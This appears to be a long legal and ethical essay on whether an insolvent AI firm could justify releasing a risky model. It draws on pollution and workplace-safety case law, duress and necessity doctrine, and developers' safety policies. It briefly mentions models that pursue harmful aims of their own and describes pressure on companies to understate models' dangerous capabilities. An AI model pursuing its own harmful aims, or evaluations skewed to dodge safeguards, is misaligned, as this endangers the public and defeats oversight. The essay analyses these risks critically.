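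The judges gave Reserve time to move its waste onto land. They suggested that Minnesota decide on a site within about a year. If the state and the company couldn't agree on one, Reserve would have another year to shut the plant down. The evidence about the air was stronger, so the company had to start reducing its dust immediately, to a level like St Paul's. Towns already getting filtered water would continue to get it. Either side could ask for a different timetable if new medical evidence appeared.

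On appeal, the Eighth Circuit was prepared to see the plant close permanently, with the loss of thousands of jobs, because of an unproven danger. It disagreed with Lord about how quickly this should happen. Reserve didn't stop discharging into the lake until 1980, about five years after the appeal, which was as long as the delay Lord had found unacceptable.

A delay is easier to defend when a danger builds up slowly. Another year of asbestos adds a year's exposure to the 20 years people have already had, whereas an AI model could cause a disaster in its first week. A company can also stop dumping waste, but it cannot take back copies of a model it has published. A court that followed the Eighth Circuit might therefore give the example firm its remaining year to make the model safer or find other income, but it would have less reason to let the firm release the model in the meantime.

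### Damage that money can repair

In *Boomer v. Atlantic Cement Company* (1970), New York's highest court allowed a cement plant near Albany to keep operating if the company paid for the damage that its dust, smoke and vibration caused to neighbouring properties. The company had invested more than $45 million in the plant and employed over 300 people there. The permanent damage to the neighbours came to $185,000. The court granted an order that would close the plant but agreed to lift it once the company paid them that sum.

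The result broke with the court's own precedents, even though the investment was worth more than 240 times the damage. In 1913 the court had ordered a pulp mill worth more than $1 million to stop polluting a creek, although the pollution cost the farmer downstream only about $100 a year. The judges thought a rich company had no right to take a poor neighbour's property merely because it could make more money from it. A few courts have therefore been willing to close a business over harm much less serious than a danger to life.

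Judge Matthew Jasen, dissenting in *Boomer*, objected that the majority was licensing a continuing wrong, since the company could buy the right to pollute and would then have little reason to look for a way to stop. He would have given it 18 months to control the dust or close. The majority thought one company was unlikely to solve a problem that the whole cement industry had failed to solve, especially within 18 months.

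Both positions are bad for the example firm. Jasen would close the business if it couldn't make itself safe. The majority would let it continue only if it paid everyone it harmed, and the example firm couldn't, because its whole value would come to $10,000 for each person killed. The firm's case is also weaker on the balance of losses. Even if deaths should be given a dollar value, its loss is only 7.7 times the value of the expected deaths, whereas the company's loss in *Boomer* was more than 240 times the harm to its neighbors.

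### An oily floor and a heavy jack

The English case *Latimer v. AEC* (1953) concerned an everyday risk at work. A rainstorm flooded a vehicle factory, and the water mixed with oil and left the floor slippery. The staff spread all the sawdust they had, but it didn't cover the whole floor. Latimer, a worker, slipped while moving a heavy barrel and injured his ankle. The trial judge thought the company should have closed that part of the factory. The House of Lords, then Britain's highest court, disagreed, because no one had shown that the danger was serious enough for a sensible employer to stop work and send the night shift home.

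AEC stood to lose a few hours' production, not to become insolvent, and the House of Lords held that this loss justified a small risk of an injury like Latimer's. A court can therefore weigh a company's commercial interests even when its survival is not at stake. But the decision depended on the risk being small, and the Lords' reasoning implies that AEC would have had to close the factory if the danger had been grave enough.

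In *Watt v. Hertfordshire County Council* (1954), firemen were called to help a woman trapped under a heavy vehicle. The lorry fitted to carry the large jack they needed was out on another job, so they put the jack on an ordinary lorry with nothing to hold it in place. When the driver braked, the jack moved and injured one of the firemen. The Court of Appeal rejected his claim for damages. Lord Justice Denning said that one must balance a risk against the purpose of taking it, and that "the commercial end to make profit is very different from the human end" of saving life or limb. He added that the injured man would have won if a business had done the same thing without an emergency.

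Denning was contrasting a person in danger with a business making money, and a company short of cash is still a business, even if it calls its insolvency an emergency. He didn't say that profit counts for nothing, which would have been hard to reconcile with *Latimer*. The two decisions fit together if saving a life can justify a larger risk than keeping a business running can. Both also concerned risks to an employer's own workers, and a fireman expects to face some danger, whereas the example firm would endanger people who took no such job.

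### Safety standards that ruin some companies

Legislators can also decide in advance how much a company's survival should count. America's Occupational Safety and Health Act of 1970 requires the government, when it regulates poisonous substances at work, to protect every employee's health "to the extent feasible". In 1978 the Occupational Safety and Health Administration (OSHA) used this power to limit cotton dust in textile mills. Breathing the dust causes byssinosis, or brown lung, which can leave people permanently short of breath and contribute to death from heart failure. An estimated 35,000 current and retired mill workers, 1 in 12, had the most disabling form of the disease. OSHA expected the standard to cost the industry $656.5 million and gave it four years to comply.

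In *American Textile Manufacturers Institute v. Donovan* (1981), usually called the Cotton Dust case, the industry argued that OSHA had to show that the costs of its cotton dust standard were reasonable in relation to the benefits. The U.S. Supreme Court disagreed, holding that Congress had already weighed costs against benefits when it put workers' health above every consideration except feasibility. This is stricter than the British rule of gross disproportion, because a company can't refuse a feasible measure however far the cost exceeds the benefit.

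OSHA set the limit it considered feasible for yarn making, 200 micrograms of dust per cubic metre of air, even though it expected about 13% of the workers there still to get at least a mild form of the disease. A union had asked for a limit of 100, but OSHA thought the industry lacked the technology to achieve it. The industry wanted 500, which would have left about 25% of the workers with the disease.

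"Feasible" has an economic meaning as well as a technical one. In a 1974 case about workplace asbestos, the federal appeals court in Washington decided that a standard could be feasible even if it put some employers out of business. The judges gave the example of an employer that had fallen behind the rest of its industry in protecting workers and could no longer afford to catch up. A standard that put the whole industry out of business would not be feasible. OSHA followed this approach in 1978, when it accepted that some marginal cotton mills might close but found that the industry would survive. The U.S. Supreme Court let that finding stand.

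The rule makes economic sense. When a single mill closes, its customers can buy their yarn elsewhere, so society loses much less than the owner does. And if the government exempted every mill that couldn't afford clean air, those mills could undercut the ones that had paid for it. Both reasons apply to an AI company that asks for leniency because it can't afford safety measures that its rivals can.

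The example firm could object that it isn't the laggard, since it would fail for withholding a dangerous model while its rivals, which might be no safer, went on selling theirs. This is a fair complaint about acting alone, but it has much less force against a standard that applies to everyone, because rivals that had to withhold equally dangerous models could not take the firm's customers. The signatories of *Pacing the Frontier* wanted governments to help slow the whole industry for much the same reason.

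The rule would be more generous to AI companies if none of them could meet the standard, because a law that required only feasible precautions would then let them all keep operating, as OSHA let the mills keep operating at 200 micrograms. Congress accepted that result for a disease that disables workers one at a time, but it would be strange to accept it for a danger that might kill millions. The Cotton Dust decision would not prevent Congress from passing a stricter law.

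In a dissent that the Chief Justice joined, Justice William Rehnquist argued that Congress had used the word "feasible" to avoid the hard choice of how to strike the balance, and had unconstitutionally left that choice to OSHA. The majority's interpretation is still the law, but his objection is a reason not to assume that every legislator who voted for the act had a considered view about closing businesses.

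OSHA must also show that a danger is significant before regulating it. In a 1980 case about benzene, four of the justices wrote that a 1 in a billion chance of dying of cancer from a drink of chlorinated water would clearly not be significant, but that a reasonable person might well consider a 1 in 1,000 chance of death from regularly breathing petrol fumes significant. The risk to each person from the example firm's release is between these, at 1 in 8 million, or 1 in 10,000 if the accident would kill everyone. But the justices were considering the risk to an individual, and a 1 in 8 million risk matters far more when it falls on the whole world than when it falls on the workers in one factory.

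### When closure has prevailed

| Case | What the business stood to lose | The danger or damage | How certain it was | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Krupp | The plant and the officials' posts | Captivity, hunger and risk of death for thousands | Certain | The plea of necessity failed |
| Reserve Mining | 3,367 jobs and a $350 million investment | Cancer among the public | Plausible but unproved | Time to clean up, then closure |
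| Cotton Dust | $656.5 million and some marginal mills | Disabling lung disease among workers | Well established | The standard stood |
| *Boomer* | Over 300 jobs and a $45 million investment | $185,000 of damage to property | Certain | The plant paid and stayed open |
| *Latimer* | A few hours' production | A worker's fall | Unlikely | The factory could stay open |

Except in the 1913 pulp mill case, these courts and regulators were willing to sacrifice a business only to protect people's lives or health. The size of the business mattered less than one might expect. Reserve had about ten times as many workers as the cement plant and a far larger investment, yet Reserve was the one facing permanent closure if it couldn't clean up.

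When the harm was serious, doubt about the danger affected how quickly a business had to stop more than whether it had to. Lord and the appeal judges differed by a few years on how soon a business had to stop creating an unproved risk of cancer, and the cotton mills got four years even though thousands of people were already ill. Only Lord was willing to close a major plant overnight, and the appeal court overruled him. The example firm can therefore point out that American judges have been reluctant to eliminate thousands of jobs at once over a danger that may never occur.

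These few cases are not a representative sample. Businesses that shut down quietly or settle out of court leave no judgment, and the best-known decisions tend to be the difficult ones. None of the courts had to consider a very small chance of millions of deaths. Wright's approach would count both the small chance and the enormous harm, but the judges who used it in the Reserve case compared a possible rise in cancer with the ruin of a few towns, and they did not quantify the cancer risk.

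Reserve had been operating for almost twenty years under government permits, and the plaintiffs wanted to stop it, so they had to prove that it was dangerous. Doubt about the danger therefore helped Reserve. A company that pleads necessity has the same burden as the defendants at Nuremberg, who had to produce enough evidence of their defence to raise a reasonable doubt about their guilt. Krupp could not meet even that fairly light burden. If nobody can tell whether the example firm's model is dangerous, the firm will find it hard to show that its own ruin would be the greater evil.

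## When a firm says its survival protects the public

So far, the example firm has asked strangers to run a risk for the sake of its investors and staff. AI companies usually argue instead that if a careful developer falls behind or fails, less careful ones will take its customers, staff and influence, and the public will be in more danger.

### What the companies have written

Anthropic makes this argument in the introduction to its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), the voluntary rules by which it manages catastrophic risks. It writes that if one developer paused to add safety measures while others carried on without strong ones, "the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace". Responsible developers would lose their ability to do safety research, and the world could be less safe as a result. Anthropic says this situation hasn't arisen yet but thinks it likely enough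 to prepare for.

Anthropic's exception for reckless rivals has grown. Williams and Freund, in *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, explain that the first policy, from 2023, committed Anthropic to pause if it couldn't put adequate safeguards in place. It could loosen its rules only in an "extreme emergency", for example if a clearly bad actor was about to cause a global catastrophe. The second version widened the exception to any rival about to pass one of Anthropic's danger thresholds without equivalent safeguards. In February 2026 Anthropic dropped the commitment to pause. It now promises some measures whatever its rivals do, and recommends stricter ones for the whole industry, but doesn't promise to follow those alone.

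If Anthropic has clear evidence that nobody else will soon match a highly capable model, it still promises to delay that model until it can make a strong argument that the catastrophic risk is contained. If all its competitors at that level can make such an argument, it promises to match or exceed their precautions, again delaying if necessary. Neither promise covers a close race against less careful rivals, which is the situation the example firm would cite as its excuse. Anthropic does say it would strongly consider pausing in other cases.

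OpenAI announced a narrower provision in *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025). Under the *Preparedness Framework* itself, OpenAI may lower its safeguards against a dangerous capability if another developer releases a model with that capability and no comparable safeguards. OpenAI must first rigorously confirm the release, then judge that the change won't meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm. It must also acknowledge the change publicly and keep its own safeguards more protective than the other developer's.

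This provision suits some dangers better than others. A terrorist who can already get help from a rival's unguarded model gains little from a second one, so a weaker filter at OpenAI might add little risk. But if the danger is that a model will pursue harmful aims of its own, a dangerous model at OpenAI would add to the risk even if a rival already had one.

### Lives against lives

The firm claims that withholding the model would lead to more deaths than releasing it. Its insolvency matters in this argument only because it would cause those deaths. If the argument works, the firm no longer has to claim that its investors' savings outweigh strangers' lives, and avoids the difficulty of weighing lost pensions against deaths.

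Moving danger onto strangers also becomes less of a problem, because the release would protect the same people it endangers. Suppose the firm's failure would raise the risk from its rivals by 3 in 10,000. Each person's chance of being killed would then rise by about 1 in 2.7 million if the firm failed, but by only 1 in 8.2 million if it released its model. Everyone, including people who own no shares and never use AI, would have a reason to prefer the release.

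The release adds 1 in 10,000 to the risk of catastrophe, so the firm's failure must raise the risk from others by more than 1 in 10,000 for the argument to succeed. This threshold is the same whether the accident would kill 10 million people or everyone, provided it would be equally bad whichever company caused it. Someone who thinks an act must save five lives for each one it takes would require a rise of 5 in 10,000, though that standard seems too strict when the same people bear both risks.

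How large a difference the firm has to make to its rivals depends on how dangerous they already are:

| Risk from rivals while the firm survives | Proportional rise needed to break even | Rise needed at five to one |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 10,000 | 100% | 500% |
| 1 in 1,000 | 10% | 50% |
| 1 in 100 | 1% | 5% |

If the rivals' models are harmless, the firm's failure can't do much damage by leaving the market to them. If those models carry a 1 in 100 chance of catastrophe, the firm only has to show that its failure would make them slightly more than 1% more dangerous. But nobody can estimate the industry's total risk to within 1%, so a critic could claim just as plausibly that the firm's failure would make its rivals 1% safer.

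### What the firm would have to show

The argument works only if the firm is in real danger of failing. If releasing the model carries a 1 in 10,000 risk of catastrophe, and withholding it has only a one in five chance of causing the firm to fail, then release lowers the overall risk only if the firm's failure would raise the risk from rivals by more than 5 in 10,000.

Anthropic's version of the argument doesn't mention insolvency. A solvent company that drops from first place to fourth also loses some influence, so a firm with $131 billion in hand could use the argument to support a risky release. This version is more useful to companies and more worrying for everyone else, because a firm can fear falling behind at any time, while few can honestly say they are about to fail.

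The firm's failure must also cause its rivals to do something more dangerous than they otherwise would. The common defense that someone else will release a dangerous model if the firm doesn't is not enough. If a rival will release one regardless, the firm's release adds to the danger. If the rival would release an equally dangerous model only after the firm failed, the two options are equally dangerous. The defense succeeds only if the rival would respond by doing something more dangerous than the firm's release, perhaps by spending the money from its new customers on building more powerful models sooner.

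The firm's departure might instead slow the race. Its rivals hurry partly because a strong competitor is close behind them, and the firm's best engineers might refuse to work for them.

The firm also has to show that its rivals are less careful. When OpenAI judges whether its safeguards are sufficient, it considers the danger from other companies' models, but it relies on public evidence about their protections. A company knows about its own unpublished precautions and may know nothing about a rival's, so it can easily think itself more careful even when both are equally careful.

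Finally, if the firm says that its influence makes its rivals safer, it has to explain how. Holden Karnofsky, who led the rewriting of Anthropic's policy, offers a plausible mechanism in *Responsible Scaling Policy v3* (2026). He writes that in the present political climate, legislators will more readily require practices that developers already follow than practices nobody has tried. A company that runs a safeguard without losing its customers shows that legislators could require it of everyone. If a company ruined itself by being careful, legislators might conclude that they could not require the same care of others.

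### Every firm can make the same claim

According to Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development*, the chief executives of Anthropic and Google DeepMind have both suggested that no single company can slow AI development without help from regulators. If five companies each say they must keep going because the other four are less careful, at most one can be right. But if all five act on this argument and release models like the example firm's, together they add 5 in 10,000 to the total risk, or 5,000 expected deaths.

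One of the five firms may still be right, even if the others are wrong. The case is harder if all five are right that their own failure would make things worse. Even if they were equally careful, each might correctly expect that, if it failed, the others would use its customers' money to build something more dangerous. Each release would then reduce the risk, given what the other firms were doing, but everyone would be safer if none of them released anything.

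A company in that position has a reason to release its model but no reason to oppose a rule that stops all five. If it lobbied against such a rule, it would be helping to create the emergency it uses as an excuse. In an Anthropic Institute essay quoted by Lawfare, Anthropic says it expects that it would slow down or temporarily pause if other developers near the frontier verifiably did the same. Constellation Research's *My internal monologue reading Anthropic's big idea posts* quotes the essay's warning that a slowdown could leave everyone less safe if it "simply lets the least cautious actors catch up".

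Such a promise requires nothing of a company if the others never stop. Anthropic attributes the change in its policy to a collective action problem like the prisoner's dilemma. Karnofsky doesn't regard the race as a coordination problem, because he thinks some companies not far behind the leaders would see a rival's pause as an opportunity. The mathematician Noah Giansiracusa also thinks a pause is unworkable. He told Scientific American that "Elon Musk would never slow down" (*Anthropic warns AI could soon start improving itself. Critics aren't convinced*).

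If they are right, waiting for a voluntary agreement is pointless, and a careful company should put more effort into getting governments to stop its rivals. Williams and Freund think Anthropic does less to get stronger regulation than its own argument requires, though they recognise that the political climate makes this difficult. In the comments on *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, one critic objects to treating political will as something companies can't influence, and argues that frontier developers could help create it by telling the public that a pause is possible and desirable.

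### Judging one's own carefulness

A firm that says its survival protects the public also judges whether that is true. According to Williams and Freund, if Anthropic had kept its promise to pause but relied on the exception for rivals, it would have had an incentive to argue that its model added little risk even when it added a lot.

Karnofsky felt a similar pressure under Anthropic's old policy, which would have required the company to slow down or stop if it found that a model had crossed one of the higher danger thresholds. He describes "an enormous amount of pressure" to find that its models lacked the relevant capabilities, although he doesn't think the company made any unreasonable decisions.

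Removing the automatic pause makes it easier for a firm to report a high risk honestly. But such a report no longer stops the release, and the firm may instead face pressure to conclude that its rivals are worse.

Anthropic has put some checks on the comparison with its rivals. If it thinks the danger from the whole industry is high and justifies going ahead partly by its rivals' behaviour, it must explain how its precautions compare with theirs, what good it does by continuing, and what it has done to encourage regulation. If the comparison plays a major role in the decision, the board and the company's trust must both approve the risk report. This is a better check than approval by the chief executive alone, because the trustees have no financial stake in the company.

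The decision still rests with the company. Mowshowitz concludes from the prospectus that Anthropic's founders and employees can together overrule the trust. Outside experts have to review a risk report only if the trust asks them to, or if the report covers a highly capable model and Anthropic has removed important information from the public version. One of Karnofsky's critics points out that Dario Amodei stood to become a billionaire when Anthropic went public. A court would hardly let a defendant with so much at stake decide his own case, though the stake doesn't show that Amodei's judgement is wrong.

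OpenAI's condition that its safeguards stay more protective than the rival's still lets it weaken them a lot. Suppose OpenAI blocks 99% of dangerous requests and the rival blocks 50%. OpenAI could drop to 60% and still meet the condition, so the main limit is the separate requirement not to increase the overall risk. OpenAI also judges whether it meets that requirement, although it promises to share information to support its claim to be more protective.

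### Keeping the safety work without the firm

Even if a firm's safety work protects the public, that work might be able to continue without the firm. A buyer could keep the safety researchers together and go on using their methods. The example firm has no buyer, but its researchers could still take their knowledge to rivals and make those rivals more careful.

A closed firm's former staff could make its rivals more capable. In a discussion of whether an AI company should close voluntarily, commenters worry that competitors would poach its staff and technology. One commenter expects that the American government would demand the models, chips and research on national security grounds and give them to a less careful contractor. Another thinks the chance of this is about even. A firm can prevent some of this by deleting a dangerous model before it closes, but its engineers could still take their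 knowledge to a rival.

The writer Michael Dickens, who started that discussion, suggests in *A frontier AI company should shut down* that a company could stop developing frontier models and spend everything it has on safety research and international coordination until the money runs out. A research institute with 1,000 staff who cost $1 million each would need $1 billion a year. Anthropic's cash would fund the institute for more than a century, if Anthropic's suppliers of computing power didn't claim the money first. The example firm has at most a year, so it could do much less.

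Companies sometimes reply that safety researchers need access to the most powerful models. Dickens answers that many kinds of safety research don't require it, that researchers can study the models that already exist, and that a company could negotiate access to its rivals' latest ones. The last suggestion is the weakest, because the argument for staying in business depends on those rivals caring little about safety. But the rivals might agree if the work also made their products more reliable.

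Some commenters prefer a less drastic version in which a company stops training more powerful models but keeps selling and improving its existing ones. For a while, this would preserve its income, its staff and some of its influence. Customers would probably leave as rivals' models got better, but a company that hasn't tried this can't say it has no alternative to a dangerous release.

### Closing as a warning

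Dickens mainly proposes that one of the leading companies shut down completely and announce that it did so because nobody knows how to make powerful AI safe. He thinks the closure of a company worth hundreds of billions of dollars would make governments take the danger seriously and show other companies that restraint is possible. He admits it probably wouldn't produce an agreement to slow down, but thinks it has a better chance than racing ahead and doing some safety research on the side.

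He dismisses the worry that investors might sue. He believes Anthropic could legally choose to shut down because it is a public benefit corporation, but he is less sure about OpenAI. In any case, he writes of risking everyone's lives to avoid a lawsuit, "I almost can't think of a worse excuse." One commenter suggests that a company planning to sell shares to the public should first secure the power to shut itself down. A board that failed to do this would have little basis for claiming later that its investors had left it no choice.

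The example firm's calculation would change if its closure served as an effective warning. Suppose its rivals carry a 1 in 100 risk, and its closure has a 5% chance of persuading governments to adopt rules that halve that risk. On average, the warning would lower the risk by 2.5 in 10,000. The release would then be the safer choice only if losing the firm raised the risk from its rivals in other ways by more than 3.5 in 10,000. The 5% is invented, but the example shows that a closure could be worthwhile even if governments probably wouldn't adopt the rules.

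Many of Dickens's commenters doubt that anyone would understand the warning. People might say the company closed because it knew it couldn't win the race. One commenter imagines an unscrupulous rival announcing the next day that AI has become so powerful that a competitor shut itself down, and inviting investors to fund a safer version. Others fear that if Anthropic closed during its conflict with the White House, the government would appear to have beaten it.

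These replies are most convincing against a firm that, like the example firm, is about to run out of money anyway. If a profitable company gave up a business worth more than a trillion dollars, its decision would be much harder to explain as a failure. Nobody in the discussion could find a company that had closed for a similar reason. The nearest case was Patagonia, the clothing company, whose owners transferred 98% of its stock, all of it nonvoting, to a nonprofit for climate causes in 2022. Patagonia stayed in business, so we can learn little from its example about how governments would react to a closure.

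Karnofsky has a different objection, which also applies to a pause. Developers may spend a long time unable to show that their models are either safe or dangerous. In May 2025 Anthropic introduced stronger protections against biological weapons because it could no longer make a good enough case that the risk was low. More than nine months later, even after paying for a large randomised trial, it still had no compelling evidence that the risk was high. Karnofsky thinks that if a company stopped on its own in such a period, most people would accuse it of raising a false alarm.

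He accepts that a unilateral pause might one day be the best way to raise the alarm. Dickens asks people who think a company should stop later, but not now, how they will know when the time has come and why anyone should trust the company to follow through. Since the February revision, Anthropic has given only part of an answer. It has promised to delay a dangerous model if it has a clear lead, but it hasn't said how much danger would make it stop if it doesn't.

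### Whether restraint has spread

Some evidence suggests that one company's safety policy can influence others. When it published the revision, Anthropic (2026) reported that OpenAI and Google DeepMind had adopted broadly similar frameworks within a few months of its first policy in 2023. It also reported that some companies had introduced filters similar to its own against biological weapons, and that California, New York and the European Union had begun to require developers to publish plans for managing catastrophic risks. Williams and Freund count 11 other companies with similar frameworks, many of them modelled on Anthropic's.

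Anthropic has an interest in taking credit for these changes, and some would probably have happened without the company, since Karnofsky and METR were promoting the idea at the time. Publishing a framework costs a company much less than withholding a product. Anthropic had hoped that governments and other companies would act together once models reached its danger thresholds, and it admits that this mostly didn't happen.

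Costlier acts of restraint have been rarer. In the spring of 2026, Anthropic declined to release its model Mythos publicly, saying it was too good at finding software vulnerabilities. OpenAI limited the release of a new model that June, but at the government's request. Axios reports that Sam Altman said a security breach involving the AI company Hugging Face had forced OpenAI to pause its own model training. He later said that the industry might have to pace AI development to give society time to prepare. OpenAI limited the release and paused training in response to a government request and a security breach, not the good example of a rival that was supposed to prompt such restraint.

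Influence can also make other companies less careful. Williams and Freund worry that companies which copied Anthropic's original policy will use the February revision as an excuse to weaken their own commitments, without publishing the additional reports that Anthropic promised in exchange. If they do, the careful firm's effort to stay competitive will have increased the risk from its rivals, and that increase should be added to the danger from its own model.

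Some of a firm's good influence also outlasts the firm. If Anthropic closed tomorrow, California would still require its rivals to publish their safety plans, and those rivals could keep using the filters they had copied. The example firm can count only the influence that would disappear with it, such as future safeguards that nobody else would have invented.

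## Does an excuse require less than a justification?

Suppose the example firm releases its model and a court later decides that saving the firm came nowhere near justifying the danger. The people responsible could then admit that the release was wrong and ask to be excused, arguing that almost anyone facing the ruin of their company and career would have done the same. They would not have to show that the firm's failure would have been worse than the danger to the public. But the law excuses people only for giving way to a few kinds of threat, which seldom include bankruptcy.

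### Threats that can excuse a crime

Section 2.09 of the Model Penal Code, on duress, excuses someone who commits a crime because of the use or threat of "unlawful force" against them or another person. The excuse applies only if "a person of reasonable firmness" in the same situation couldn't have resisted the pressure. The encyclopedia article *Excuse* gives the example of a chiropractor who filed false medical claims for a gangster and said the gangster would otherwise have killed him.

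The example firm's chief executive could not meet the first of these conditions. Lenders who demand repayment and rivals who win customers with a better product use no force and break no law. A court would therefore reject the plea without having to consider how much pressure a reasonable person could withstand.

Section 35 of the German Criminal Code excuses someone who acts to avert a "present danger to life, limb or liberty" from themselves, a relative or another person close to them, if there is no other way to avert it. The danger doesn't have to come from a human threat. If a driver's brakes fail on a mountain road and he runs over a person lying there to avoid going over a cliff, Section 35 could excuse him, but Section 2.09 could do so only if somebody had forced him to run the person over. *Situational Duress*, from Joshua Dressler's textbook on criminal law, gives the argument that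 duress should also cover natural threats because they can be as compelling as human ones.

A market that turns against a company is also a danger that nobody intends, but section 35 wouldn't excuse the firm's managers, because it leaves out property and jobs. Here German law requires more for an excuse than for a justification. Section 34, the rule on justification, includes property and covers dangers to anyone, whereas section 35 covers only dangers to people close to the person who acts. A manager can therefore argue that saving the investors' money was right, but if that argument fails, the manager can't use fear for the money as an excuse.

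### Why the loss of a company is left out

The drafters of the Model Penal Code explained in their commentary that threats to property or reputation don't have enough power over people of reasonable firmness to deserve consideration. According to *General Principles*, from the same textbook, the older common law required a threat of death or serious injury, so economic hardship wasn't enough either.

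Rich (2016), in *The Moral Agency of Corporations and its Implications for Criminal Law Theory*, defends this view for companies. Rich reserves duress for fear so strong that it stops people from thinking properly, like the fear of a parent who sees someone point a loaded gun at their child. A good manager will worry about losing the company but ought to resist that worry. Rich would therefore refuse the excuse to a company that falsified its accounts because its creditors had threatened to call in all their loans at once, and even to a charity that paid a bribe to stop a lawsuit from closing it, although people would die without the charity's work. Rich suggests that the charity might have a better chance with necessity if it could prove that it had prevented much more harm than it caused.

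Rich also argues that employees who lose their jobs may go hungry but won't be maimed or killed. The Pennsylvania study of job loss suggests this is a little too simple, since it implies about 4 to 8 extra deaths among the example firm's staff in the first year. But each person's risk of dying that year rises by at most about 1.5 in 1,000. If a court treated such a small increase as a present danger to life, almost anyone who broke the law to keep a job could plead that danger as an excuse.

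The Swiss rule is broader than the German one. Article 18 of the *Swiss Criminal Code of 21 December 1937* covers immediate danger to "honour, property or other interests of high value" as well as to life and freedom. A person who couldn't reasonably have been expected to give up the threatened interest commits no offence. This seems fairer to some defendants, because a farmer may dread losing the family farm more than a week of unlawful imprisonment, which the German list covers. A court must still decide what it is reasonable to expect of people, and it is reasonable to expect a board to give up a company rather than endanger ten million strangers.

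### Whether the harm must be in proportion

Section 2.09 does not explicitly compare the harm threatened with the harm done. One reason to leave out that comparison is that an excuse is a concession to human weakness. According to the commentary the Hawaii State Legislature publishes on its own version of the section, the law ought not to condemn what most people would do in similar circumstances. A parent whose child has been kidnapped is just as frightened if the kidnapper demands that the parent kill two people instead of one. On this view, the strength of the fear matters much more than the number of victims.

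In *R. v. Perka, Nelson, Hines and Johnson* (1984), the Supreme Court of Canada tried to combine this idea with a requirement of proportion. Smugglers taking marijuana from Colombia to Alaska sought shelter on the Canadian coast after their ship broke down in bad weather, and ran aground. They unloaded the cargo on the orders of the captain, who feared the ship would capsize, and prosecutors charged them with importing it. Justice Brian Dickson treated necessity as an excuse for people whose instincts leave them no real choice, like a lost climber who breaks into a cabin to avoid freezing to death. But he said that no rational system of justice could excuse someone for doing a greater harm to avoid a lesser one. *Necessity and Death* reports that in 2001 the court still regarded the defence as an excuse and required the harm inflicted not to be disproportionate to the harm avoided.

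Dickson had in mind an example from the legal theorist George Fletcher, in which someone threatens to break a man's finger unless he blows up a city. Galloway, in *Necessity as a Justification*, agrees that the man has no excuse but rejects Dickson's reason. Suppose the man is in excruciating pain that will stop only if he destroys the city. The city still matters far more than his pain, so he would have no excuse under Dickson's rule. Galloway thinks we might hold him blameless, because everyone has a limit to the pain they can bear. The man with the threatened finger is a coward because we expect people to learn to resist minor threats, "especially when so much is at stake".

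So even a critic of the proportion rule lets the stakes affect how much resistance we can demand. Australia's Attorney-General's Department says in its guide to the federal criminal code that duress fails if giving in wasn't a reasonable response, so people must sometimes endure the harm. The Rome Statute, the treaty that created the International Criminal Court, goes further. Its article 31, which CJAD's *Necessity* discusses alongside the German rule, allows duress only if the person doesn't intend to cause a greater harm than the one they are trying to avoid.

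English law doesn't allow duress as a defence to murder. Tamblyn (2015), in *Necessity and Murder*, suggests as a reason that someone who kills under duress transfers to the victim a danger of death that had threatened only the killer. *Excuse* quotes the question raised in *Abbott v The Queen* of whether there is any limit to the number of people you may kill to save yourself and your family. It is hard to explain why there should be a limit if only the strength of the fear matters.

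The two views disagree most about people in extreme pain or terror. When the threat is smaller, people can still resist it, and the number of others in danger is a reason to do so. Losing a company is painful, but founders and employees go through it every year and can still make decisions. So neither view fully excuses the chief executive.

The chief executive could reply that the firm didn't blow up a city but only created a 1 in 10,000 chance of a disaster. The odds do matter. If a man could save his finger from being broken by pressing a button with a 1 in 10,000 chance of killing one stranger, many people would forgive him, and some would say he did nothing wrong. Tamblyn notes that several theorists, including Jeremy Horder and Antony Duff, think duress can be a justification in some cases and an excuse in others. But if the button has the same chance of killing ten million people,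 the expected number of deaths is 1,000, and we can reasonably ask someone to put up with a broken finger to avoid that.

It may also be true that most heads of AI companies would release the model. But if an excuse covered whatever most people in a given position would do, executives would be excused for giving way to competition whenever everyone in their industry did. Galloway argues that we excuse the climber because we see no reason to want him to restrain his reaction, not merely because the reaction is normal, since people can restrain normal urges. We do have an obvious reason to want executives to restrain the urge to save their companies at the public's expense.

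### Whether a company can be afraid

A company that pleads duress has to show that it acted out of fear. According to Rich, the legal theorists Andrew Simester and François Tanguay-Renaud deny that groups can have emotions. But Tanguay-Renaud thinks a group might be excused for a mistake of fact, including one its members made out of fear. That excuse wouldn't help a firm that understood the danger and went ahead.

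Rich, like Collins, thinks companies can have emotions through their members, and offers two invented arms companies as a test. Each has five directors, who must vote on whether to sell weapons to a criminal gang. At the first company, two directors want the sale out of greed. The gang kidnaps the child of one of the other three, who changes his vote, and the sale passes by three votes to two. Rich thinks this company didn't act under duress, because most of the votes for the sale came from greed. At the second company, only one director is greedy, so the gang kidnaps relatives of two others and gets the same result, but this time the company acts mainly out of fear.

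Rich wouldn't excuse the second company either. Two of its directors voted against the sale and were under no threat, yet they went along with the crime when they should have tried to stop it. A company deserves an excuse only if fear has spread through nearly all of it. Rich adapted the example from the case of IG Farben, the German chemical company whose directors said after the war that the Nazis would have harmed them and their families if they had refused to cooperate. On Rich's account, the tribunal accepted this defence on several counts, but it didn't excuse the directors' decision to build a factory beside Auschwitz so that they could use the camp's slave labour. The tribunal that tried Krupp rejected the plea of necessity.

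The only threat in the example is to the firm, not to its directors' families. Rich concludes that no person or company should ever be able to plead duress because of a threat to a company's existence. People choose to set up a company and keep it going, so Rich thinks we can expect more of a company than of a human being, who did not choose to exist.

### Individuals under pressure

The firm's managers and staff can be afraid. They may also need excuses of their own, because section 2.07 of the Model Penal Code makes people legally accountable for what they do in a company's name as if they had done it in their own.

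A board that spends months on a decision is very different from someone who gives in to a sudden threat, but the length of its discussions doesn't by itself rule out an excuse. Rich mentions a case about provocation, the partial defence for people who kill in sudden anger, in which a court held that the time it took to reload a gun was long enough for the anger to cool. Fear can last much longer. A parent may be as frightened in the third month of a child's kidnapping as on the first day.

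But time gives people a chance to find another way out. In the smuggling case, the Supreme Court of Canada held that the trial judge should have told the jury to consider whether the crew had a reasonable legal alternative. The example firm's only alternative is dissolution, but the people in it have others. A director can vote against the release, and an engineer can refuse to work on it. They might lose a job or some money, but nobody is forcing them to take part.

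Some people at the company also helped to create the emergency. Section 2.09 of the Model Penal Code denies the defence of duress to anyone who recklessly put themselves in a situation where duress was likely. An executive who borrowed heavily on the assumption that the next model would be safe enough to sell did something similar, but an engineer who joined last month had no part in that borrowing.

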